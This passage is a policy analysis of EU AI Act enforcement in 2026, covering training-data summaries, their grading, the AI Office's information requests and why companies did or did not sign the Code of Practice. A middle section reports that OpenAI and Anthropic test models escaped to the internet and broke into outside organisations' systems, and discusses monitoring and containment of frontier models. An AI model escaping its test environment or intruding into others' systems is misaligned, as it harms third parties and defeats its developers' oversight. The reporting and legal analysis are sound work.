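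The summary is supposed to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. It therefore asks for the amount of data only in broad bands. The campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that the AI Office had reduced the level of detail. The bands give very little information. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). That band has no upper limit, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro shares it with a Hugging Face model of only three billion parameters.

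Publishers would benefit most from knowing which domains a company crawled. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported early doubts about the scope of a requirement to list the top 10% of these domains. The scope has hardly mattered in practice, because by August 2026 researchers had found no provider that named the sites it crawled.

### One summary, field by field

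OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. It is one of the fuller summaries from a large developer, and OpenAI filled in every part of the form.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What outsiders still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model, on the EU market since 23 April 2026 | Little |
| Amount of data | Top band for text, images, audio and video | How far above the minimum |
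| Dates and languages | Some data from as late as February 2026, and many languages with "strong English coverage" | Which languages, and how much of each |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, plus others described by type | Which edition of Common Crawl, and the names of the others |
| Licensed data | "Other", with a note about partnerships that may include access to archives | Which partners, and whether OpenAI trained on their content |
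| Other private data | Yes, from third parties | Who they are |
| Crawled data | Collected by its crawler, GPTBot, from about 2018 to December 2025 | Any domain name |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | How much |
| Synthetic data | Made with its own models, including GPT-5.4, and with third-party models | Which third-party models |
| Other sources | Examples written by OpenAI, vendors and experienced professionals | How much |
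| Opt-outs | GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt | Which other signals OpenAI honours |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and matching against known files | Which measures OpenAI used |

The licensing question has boxes for yes and no, and OpenAI added a third. On user data, OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with the model and "Yes" for its other services. Both answers can be true, presumably because GPT-5.5 had no users while OpenAI was training it, but people were already talking to earlier models in ChatGPT. Someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI didn't train the model on user data.

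A newspaper can learn from this summary that it can block GPTBot from now on, but not whether OpenAI has already copied its articles, directly or through Common Crawl. The summary therefore gives it no better basis for a complaint or a licence negotiation than it had before.

The summary also makes it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises under the Copyright chapter. Those promises go beyond robots.txt and rely on European findings about pirate sites. The summary mentions "relevant" signals but names only robots.txt, and for piracy it cites the same American list of notorious markets that xAI cites. OpenAI may do more than it describes.

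### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which grades every summary it finds. Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form into 242 checks, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted by importance. Each check measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" grade.

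GPT-5.5 scored 68% (C+) for transparency and 48% (D+) for usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026). Its lowest usefulness scores were for its answers about public datasets (8%) and crawled data (24%), the fields that matter most to a website owner.

These grades are a reasonable guide to how much a company disclosed, but not a legal verdict. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more, so a provider can lose points without breaking any rule. One researcher does the scoring and a second checks it, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. Some results are odd. For example, OpenAI's answer on private datasets names no supplier but got 100% for usefulness, because the only quality scored under that heading was whether readers could understand the answer.

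The lab also graded a version dated 26 June, and OpenAI has since replaced it with the July text, still labelled "v1".

### GPT-5 and the year without summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a training-data summary took effect, without a summary on the Commission's template. By September, *The EU AI Act Newsletter* was reporting concerns about its compliance (Uuk, 2025). The summary was due on the day of release if GPT-5 was a new model, but not until August 2027 if it was legally a later version of a model already on the market.

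OpenAI published a short description of the training data in the documentation released with GPT-5. Google did the same for Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral for its Mistral 3 models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* concluded that all three fell far short of the detail the template requires. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether the newer models had to comply immediately.

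That uncertainty is a better excuse for the missing GPT-5 summary than for the others. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none for any model. They found four from much smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. All four got B+ or better for transparency. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

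Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that well-funded companies can surely manage what small teams did. They are right about the cost, but the small teams also had simpler training data to describe. The Swiss project used only public datasets and Bria only licensed material, while OpenAI draws on every kind of source in the template and has more to lose, to rivals and in court, by naming them.

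The large companies also had little to fear before the Commission could impose fines. In March, an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The official wanted companies to be more proactive.

Companies published their training-content summaries as the deadline approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 30 July, describes GPT-5.2 as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, so it does not settle the argument about GPT-5. The lab does not list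 GPT-5 among the models with a summary or among those missing one.

At least one company, xAI, was on time. The company, which had rejected the Transparency chapter, dated its summary for Grok 4.5 six days before the model went on the EU market.

### The requests of August 2026

Three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety and security. In the rest, the office asked companies how they comply with EU copyright law and told them to provide their training data summaries.

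Sources differ on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, says the Commission had used its powers "this week". Mondaq gives 29 August, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, posted about the requests on LinkedIn. The most likely date is 24 August, since Euractiv reported the requests before the 29th and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

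According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. That number may be slightly too high, because TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as counting more than 30 companies across both subjects. Regnier would not name the companies because, he said, these were "simple requests for information". Companies can still be fined for misleading answers.

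Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This was a sensible way to start, but it put the first formal pressure on companies that had been silent rather than on those that had published vague summaries.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October and that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

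### Who has published now

The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It lists another 46 models that it thinks need one. The total makes the industry's response look somewhat better than it is, because 20 of the 80 are Microsoft's, many of them for small or older models in its Phi series.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
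|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| IBM | Yes | 0 | – | – | 4 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| ByteDance | No | 4 | C | D to D+ | 0 |
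| Tencent | No | 1 | C+ | C | 0 |
| MiniMax | No | 1 | C+ | C | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

All 46 missing models belong to full signatories of the Code, probably because of where the researchers looked. Their list contains no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers for which they have also found no summary, so the zeros in the last column do not mean that non-signatories have documented everything.

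Some of the gaps may also be lawful. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 covers later releases "in the model lifecycle", and a similar reading might explain why GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary while GPT-5.6 Sol does not. Google uses one document to cover a whole family of models. The AI Accountability Lab objects that this hides differences in how Google trained each model, and notes that the separate summaries Anthropic and Mistral publish for models in the same family often differ in important ways.

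IBM signed all three chapters, but the lab has found no summary for any of the four Granite models on its list. WRITER, ServiceNow and Almawave also signed, and the lab has found no summaries for their models either.

The best grades went to small or publicly funded developers. Thirteen entries got B+ or better for transparency, including those from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face, Aleph Alpha and Poland's digital ministry. Not all of these developers signed the Code, but they all publish their models openly or train on data they are free to describe.

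The large companies disclose the least in areas where they face lawsuits. According to the lab, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries contain no information about the domains it crawled.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers

In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab has since added DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent to its list. The AI Office's requests may have prompted these three companies to publish, but this cannot be confirmed without the recipients' names. The companies may instead have been reacting to the start of enforcement.

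DeepSeek's summary for its V4 model has one of the lowest grades on the list. In the model's documentation, DeepSeek wrote that it "strictly" complies with laws on intellectual property and privacy, and described its sources in general terms, such as publicly available information on the internet. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* had given it zero for disclosing how it acquires data, although the company had mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed datasets. However, in October 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, named DeepSeek among ten developers that had made or promised changes after scrutiny by the regulator.

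Alibaba has disclosed less. The lab has found no training-data summary for any of Alibaba's models, and an open licence would not exempt the company from publishing one.

A company has to publish a summary only if it has placed the model on the EU market, so a missing summary does not prove a breach. Maynard makes this point about Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for which he found no summary. Moonshot does state in its technical report that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more exact than the EU's form would have required.

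### Safety frameworks

Outsiders can check less about safety, because the most detailed reports go to the AI Office, but they can see which companies publish a safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one with regulators in mind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that Google has added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, to its framework.

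Meta also has a framework, and it published a safety report on its first model after refusing to sign the Code. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages, covers cyberattacks and loss of control, and sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch. Signatories must give the AI Office a report of roughly this kind, whereas Meta released its report to the public. The report's length does not show that the tests were good, and Meta decided for itself what counted as safe enough, as signatories also do.

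The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no frameworks for the Chinese developers it covered. This suggests that the difference in who publishes frameworks is between American and Chinese developers, since Meta has published one, as the signatories have.

### Does signing predict better disclosure?

Two independent assessments have compared how much signatories and other companies disclose, but neither shows whether a safety framework would stop a dangerous release.

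The Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, with points for specific disclosures such as how they acquire data. In 2025 signatories averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories. Most of the difference came from "downstream" disclosures, which concern the model's use after release. There were only five non-signatories (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney), and scores varied widely within each group. AI21 Labs scored high, as did IBM, a signatory, while xAI scored low. The index counts xAI as a signatory, although it signed only one chapter.

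The index does not attribute the gap to the Code. It describes the policy's effect as minimal, because the Code came out midway through the research and fines were still a year away. A more likely explanation is that companies that already disclosed more were readier to sign.

By June 2026, when the Code was almost a year old, signatories disclosed only slightly more overall than other developers, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. They disclosed more about topics such as intended use, licensing and deployment guidance, but did no better on training data, copyright, bias or energy use, which the EU's rules mainly target. *MÖVE* appeared before many of the summaries were published that summer, so it may understate what signatories disclose now.

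OpenAI's training data summary for GPT-5.5 scored 14 percentage points higher for transparency than Meta's for Muse Spark, but one point lower for usefulness, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). OpenAI filled in more of the EU's form, while Meta often linked to other pages and gave the size of its audio data in tokens instead of the hours requested. Neither company named the sites it had crawled.

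xAI's answers for Grok 4.5 on languages, private data and crawled sites match OpenAI's almost word for word, as a comparison with xAI's document shows. One company had signed the Copyright and Transparency chapters and the other had refused both, yet a reader could swap many of their answers without noticing.

The lead in downstream information probably comes more from customers' needs than from the Code. Signatories such as IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sell to businesses that need to know what a model is for and how to deploy it, but have less reason to ask where the training data came from. MÖVE advises public buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation.

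## The EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Training data summaries give outsiders some evidence about copyright, but companies send most of their safety evidence to the AI Office privately. The first serious test of the safety duties involves OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during testing and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's got into those of three organisations. The European Commission has since questioned both companies and may open formal proceedings. It has not found that either company broke the AI Act, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models still being tested.

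### From private notice to formal questions

OpenAI's test began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face detected an intrusion the following week. LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026) reports that by 22 July OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the incident, which it called "unprecedented". Apparently in response, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that it had found three break-ins.

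A Commission official confirmed on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the public. The official said the companies would supply more information and, according to the Indian Express, that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

The AI Office sent its first requests on safety and security in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On 9 October she said that about ten companies had received these questions and about 20 had received the ones on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.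 Those figures roughly match Regnier's earlier total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, and said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

The same day, the AI Office's Scientific Panel, a group of independent scientists, held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed developers losing control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, sit on the panel. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the security questions covered whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

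Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking specifically into the two companies' incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These details come from an article in the news outlet Rapporteur that Uuk summarised on 24 November. Rapporteur called it a request for additional information, so the Commission may have sent a further round of questions after October.

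On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nothing had changed by 6 December.

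Formal proceedings would mean that the Commission suspects a breach but has not established one. Bloomberg notes that they could worsen relations with Washington, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But civil-society groups, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, want the Commission to follow up its questions with every power it has, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

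Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic also had incidents. Virkkunen mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators to the panel as well, according to Punto Informatico. It is unclear why press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as facing possible proceedings. Whether a company signed the Code doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Google signed all of it and Meta signed none of it.

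### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Virkkunen maintains that the EU already has the law it needs, even though it was drafted before modern AI agents existed. In Dublin on 14 October, she said that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to all advanced models "placed on the European market", whether the provider is based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). A model being tested may not have been placed on the market.

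Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed solely for scientific research. After Euronews' report, legal experts therefore doubted that the Act applied to the July incidents.

This is the most natural reading for an unreleased model, and the exclusion is sensible. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing. If the Act treated every experimental model as a product, companies would have duties for models before they knew whether they could sell them.

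But OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to qualify for the science exclusion, which requires that they develop models solely for science, because their research feeds into products. The testing exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The Commission would have a weak argument that a test falls into that category once it spills onto the internet. The Act describes real-world testing as a trial outside the laboratory that is meant to gather reliable data, and neither company planned these break-ins.

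A Commission official took a different approach, saying that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. This distinction is practical because it would exempt ordinary laboratory work but cover accidents that harm outsiders.

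That line is harder to find in the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there "in the course of a commercial activity". A model that breaks into a server may affect the market, but its developer has not offered it to anyone. The Act mentions effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, but that definition determines which risks a provider has to manage, not which models the law covers.

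The official's position also depends on facts the Commission may not have had. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked the companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

### Models that never leave the company

Another argument for applying the Act is that a company can use a model heavily without selling it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes this passage and argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act's scope.

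The law firm Weil notes that the Act exempts internal models only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a frontier developer's internal models meet these conditions. A model that writes code for the next commercial model, or generates its training data, might well count as essential. A model that breaks into someone else's servers might affect people's rights by exposing personal data.

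The conditions come from recital 97 of the Act, under which the exception also does not apply to models with systemic risk. Recitals help interpret a law's articles but cannot override them, and the exclusion for testing is in an article. The Commission therefore cannot rely on the recital alone. If it could, it would easily win a case about any internal model above the threshold.

Seven months before the incidents, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four ways to bring internally deployed models and systems within the Act. All four rely on Article 2(1), which covers providers that put models on the EU market, organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. The memorandum, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also tests the four against objections, with particular attention to the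 exception for scientific research.

The rule on output seems to fit a case where an agent in California sends commands to a European server. However, the rule applies to AI systems, while Chapter V places the safety duties on providers of models. The rule may therefore bring a company under the Act without making Article 55 apply to the model that escaped.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and that the duties last throughout it. The testing exclusion need not contradict this, since a provider might have to account for what happened during development once it releases a model, but have no such duty for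 a model it never releases.

On that reading, the answer depends on which models escaped and what the companies did with them:

| Status of the escaped model | Does the testing exclusion help the company? | What the Commission could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market in July | No, because it covers only testing before release | Whether the company met its ordinary duties under Article 55 |
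| Released in the EU later | Only until the release | Whether the risk assessment for the release took the escape into account |
| Never released | Probably, unless the internal use counts as placing it on the market | Whether the company's products depended on the model |

OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models that probably pose systemic risk, and they have duties for those in any case. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission opens proceedings, I expect it to focus on how each company manages risk, because such a case would depend less on the legal status of a single research model.

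Press reports attribute the exemption argument to outside lawyers and not to the companies. Either company could still use it later, including in court.

If the lawyers are right, the gap in the law could become more serious as models improve, because a developer has its most capable model in-house before releasing it. Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Dublin that the incidents had been small because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that they could be larger within the next few years.

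### Which incidents must companies report?

The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results, such as serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that causes little damage may not qualify. According to Hardwareluxx, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in the attack, but other customer-facing models and datasets on its platform were unaffected.

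Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, so the AI Office has probably heard the argument.

In September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a library of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow the EU's rules, which goes further than the spokesperson's statement. The article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

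OpenAI seems to have treated the Hugging Face case differently, since Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of that hack under the AI Act. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act did not apply, though a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that the Act required it to.

The uncertainty is a poor reason for companies to stay silent. Reporting a minor incident takes little effort, and it helps the AI Office see whether small failures are becoming more common. But a company can reasonably worry that the AI Office will treat a formal report as an admission that the incident was serious.

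### What cooperation shows

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's, because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. OpenAI had less choice, since Hugging Face had already detected the attack and was likely to look for the source. Even so, OpenAI published a technical report and disclosed the role of a model the public had never seen. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, said OpenAI had no malicious intent.

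The early notice to the Commission also deserves some credit, but it may have been legally required. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by July 2026, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it. If Herbosch is right about Hugging Face, OpenAI did what the law required. It is also unclear whether either company met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, because that depends on when it learned of its model's involvement.

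The AI Office judged the voluntary documents "insufficient", which could mean that the companies held back important facts or only that the officials had further questions. The later replies are even weaker evidence of goodwill, because companies must answer formal requests. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request can expect a second, after which it risks a fine. Hardwareluxx notes that it is not publicly known whether the Commission sent simple requests or formal decisions.

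A company that cooperates after an accident and reports a break-in within hours may still have failed to keep its model and infrastructure adequately secure. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misconfigured test environment that left a connection to the internet open, which sounds like an avoidable mistake. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which is harder to foresee. But OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit flaws, so it had reason to expect them to look for one.

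The escapes do not prove a breach either, because Article 55 requires adequate, not perfect, security. Anthropic found three break-ins in more than 140,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. That low rate is not very informative, since many of the runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach the internet. The Commission would need to know how many runs did, what safeguards the company had in place, and whether anyone had noticed the open connection earlier. Its question about changed practices may matter more than its question about the number of incidents, since a repeat of the same failure would be much harder to excuse.

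The inquiry could also affect how hard companies look for problems, as OpenAI worried the draft Act would in 2022. Companies would have less reason to look if Anthropic were fined over what it found by reviewing its own tests, while a rival that reviewed nothing faced no further action. But if disclosure were enough to end an inquiry, companies would have less reason to prevent further escapes.

The Commission can avoid most of this problem by asking every major developer how it reviews its tests, and by treating timely disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine. The Commission has already started asking developers, since the August requests went to about ten companies and covered security.

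## Why the companies responded differently

Signing the Code does not prevent the Commission from acting against a company. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it and may still be the first companies to face formal proceedings under the Act. Even so, seven of the nine developers in the table below signed the whole Code, while xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused to sign.

At least eight things could explain the split. The table shows where each company stood on them, mostly in July 2025, when the companies had to decide. The columns on US model reviews and on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, describe 2026.

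| Company | Response to the Code | Main customers | Known for open models | Prominent copyright suit | Safety policy for severe risks | Large EU fines | Accepts US model reviews | Covered by SB 53 | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Consumers, businesses | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Signed | Businesses | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
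| Google | Signed, with objections | Advertisers, businesses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Microsoft | Signed | Businesses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Amazon | Signed | Shoppers, businesses | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Likely | Yes |
| IBM | Signed | Businesses | Yes | No | Not prominent | No | Not reported | Unclear | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Signed, and asked for a delay | Businesses, governments | Yes | No | Not prominent | No | Not reported | Unclear | No |
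| xAI | Safety chapter only | Mostly consumers | No | No | Draft | No | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Advertisers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by June 2026 | Likely | Yes |

Every explanation has at least one company that breaks the pattern.

### Who pays for the models

A company that sells AI to other businesses has customers who ask about compliance, so it should be readier to sign than one that earns its money from advertising. All seven full signatories sell AI to businesses. Anthropic most visibly depends on business customers. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay per use. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) adds that subscriptions brought in less than 20% of its revenue in 2025, and that about 47% of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. Those partners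 sell to banks and public authorities, which have their own legal duties.

Google fits the explanation less well, because it earns most of its money from advertising and still signed. Its large cloud business could account for the decision, but this means counting Google as a business supplier after the fact. A company with both kinds of business might be expected to sign and complain, as Google did.

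Some evidence also suggests that business customers don't insist on a signature. Google and Amazon both offer Meta's Muse Spark Open to their cloud customers, so Meta's refusal to sign has not shut it out of that market. xAI rejected the Transparency chapter, which covers the documents that business customers use, but accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which matters less to a firm that only uses a model for routine tasks such as answering email. Customers probably gave most signatories a reason to sign, but they don't seem to have had much influence on xAI.

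### Open models

A developer that lets anyone download its models has less control over them after release, so it might think it cannot keep the promises in the Code. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, states that the company "may not have insight into, or control over" what others do with the AI it releases, and that it cannot guarantee that its contracts and technical safeguards will prevent misuse.

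But Mistral and IBM also release open models, and both signed. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, even though its flagship models had been closed since April, which removed the difficulty for its most capable products.

The explanation fits better if it is limited to open models with systemic risk. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and in July 2025 Meta was unusual in offering such a model for download. By Meta's own figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the Act's threshold. Developers of small open models have none of the duties that are hardest to meet once the weights are public. But this narrower explanation describes only Meta among the nine companies, so it cannot be tested on another. It also does not explain why Meta stayed out after it stopped releasing the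 weights of its best models, unless the company saw no benefit in reversing a public refusal.

### Copyright claims

Copyright claims alone do not explain which companies signed the Copyright chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it even though authors, publishers or artists had sued all four, while Meta and xAI did not.

Anthropic signed even though it was among the companies most exposed to copyright claims, which suggests that such exposure does not explain why others refused the chapter. It was defending a class action by authors when it signed, and two months later it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books that it had obtained from pirate libraries. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company still lists disputes over training data among its risks.

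The likely reason is that the lawsuits are mostly American and mostly about what companies copied years ago, while the Code's copyright chapter is about how they will collect data from now on. Signing the chapter does not admit any past infringement, and it may help a defendant show that its practices have improved. Meta, on the other hand, told investors that US courts can award damages for each copyrighted work, which could add up to a great deal given how much data a model needs. A company in that position could reasonably avoid any promise that a plaintiff might quote. Because the same legal exposure can push a company either way, it is a poor guide to whether a company will sign.

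### Safety policies already in place

For companies that already test their models for severe risks, the safety chapter mostly adds reporting and outside checks. This helps explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon accepted it. It is also the best explanation for xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter and reject the other two. xAI had published a draft safety policy by early 2025 but had no similar head start on the other chapters.

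Meta is an exception to this pattern, because it had a safety policy but did not sign the code of practice. IBM and Mistral are lesser exceptions, because they signed without such a policy. Their models were probably below the systemic-risk threshold in July 2025, so the safety chapter would have required little of them at first. An existing policy therefore seems to make signing easier without giving a company a reason to sign.

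### Past fines from European regulators

A company that the EU has fined might refuse to sign the code of practice because it expects regulators to use its commitments against it, or it might sign to improve relations. The EU had fined both Google and Meta, but only Google signed, which suggests that neither effect dominates.

The Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019, though a court later annulled the smallest fine. Google still signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. A member of the European Parliament told Bertuzzi that the Commission moved to fine Google again in the summer of 2026, this time under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. Google still signed the labelling code that July.

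Meta's disputes were more recent when it refused to sign the Code. Its quarterly report lists a €1.2 billion privacy fine from May 2023, a competition fine from November 2024 and an April 2025 Commission decision against its "subscription for no ads", which lets Europeans pay to avoid advertising. That decision came three months before Kaplan's post and affected Meta's business more than the Code could, because it concerned how the company makes money from people who do not pay.

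This timing may have influenced the tone of Meta's refusal, and it is consistent with the company's long dispute over privacy rules. But it can't fully explain why Meta and Google responded differently, because Google had paid far more in fines and had also spent years in court against the Commission.

### What a fine could cost

Fear of fines under the AI Act itself is an easier explanation to test, because the maximum fine depends on turnover. For all but small providers, the maximum is 3% of the previous financial year's worldwide turnover, equal to about eleven days of sales.

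The weight of the fine on European business depends on how much a company sells there:

ceiling as a share of EU revenue = 3% ÷ EU share of worldwide revenue

A company that makes all its sales in the EU risks a fine of 3% of its EU revenue, while a company that makes a tenth of its sales there risks 30%. The table shows this calculation for three companies of very different sizes.

| | Meta | Anthropic | Mistral AI |
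|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | $200.97 billion (2025) | $4.59 billion (2025) | €1 billion (2026, expected) |
| Maximum fine | $6.03 billion | $138 million | €30 million |
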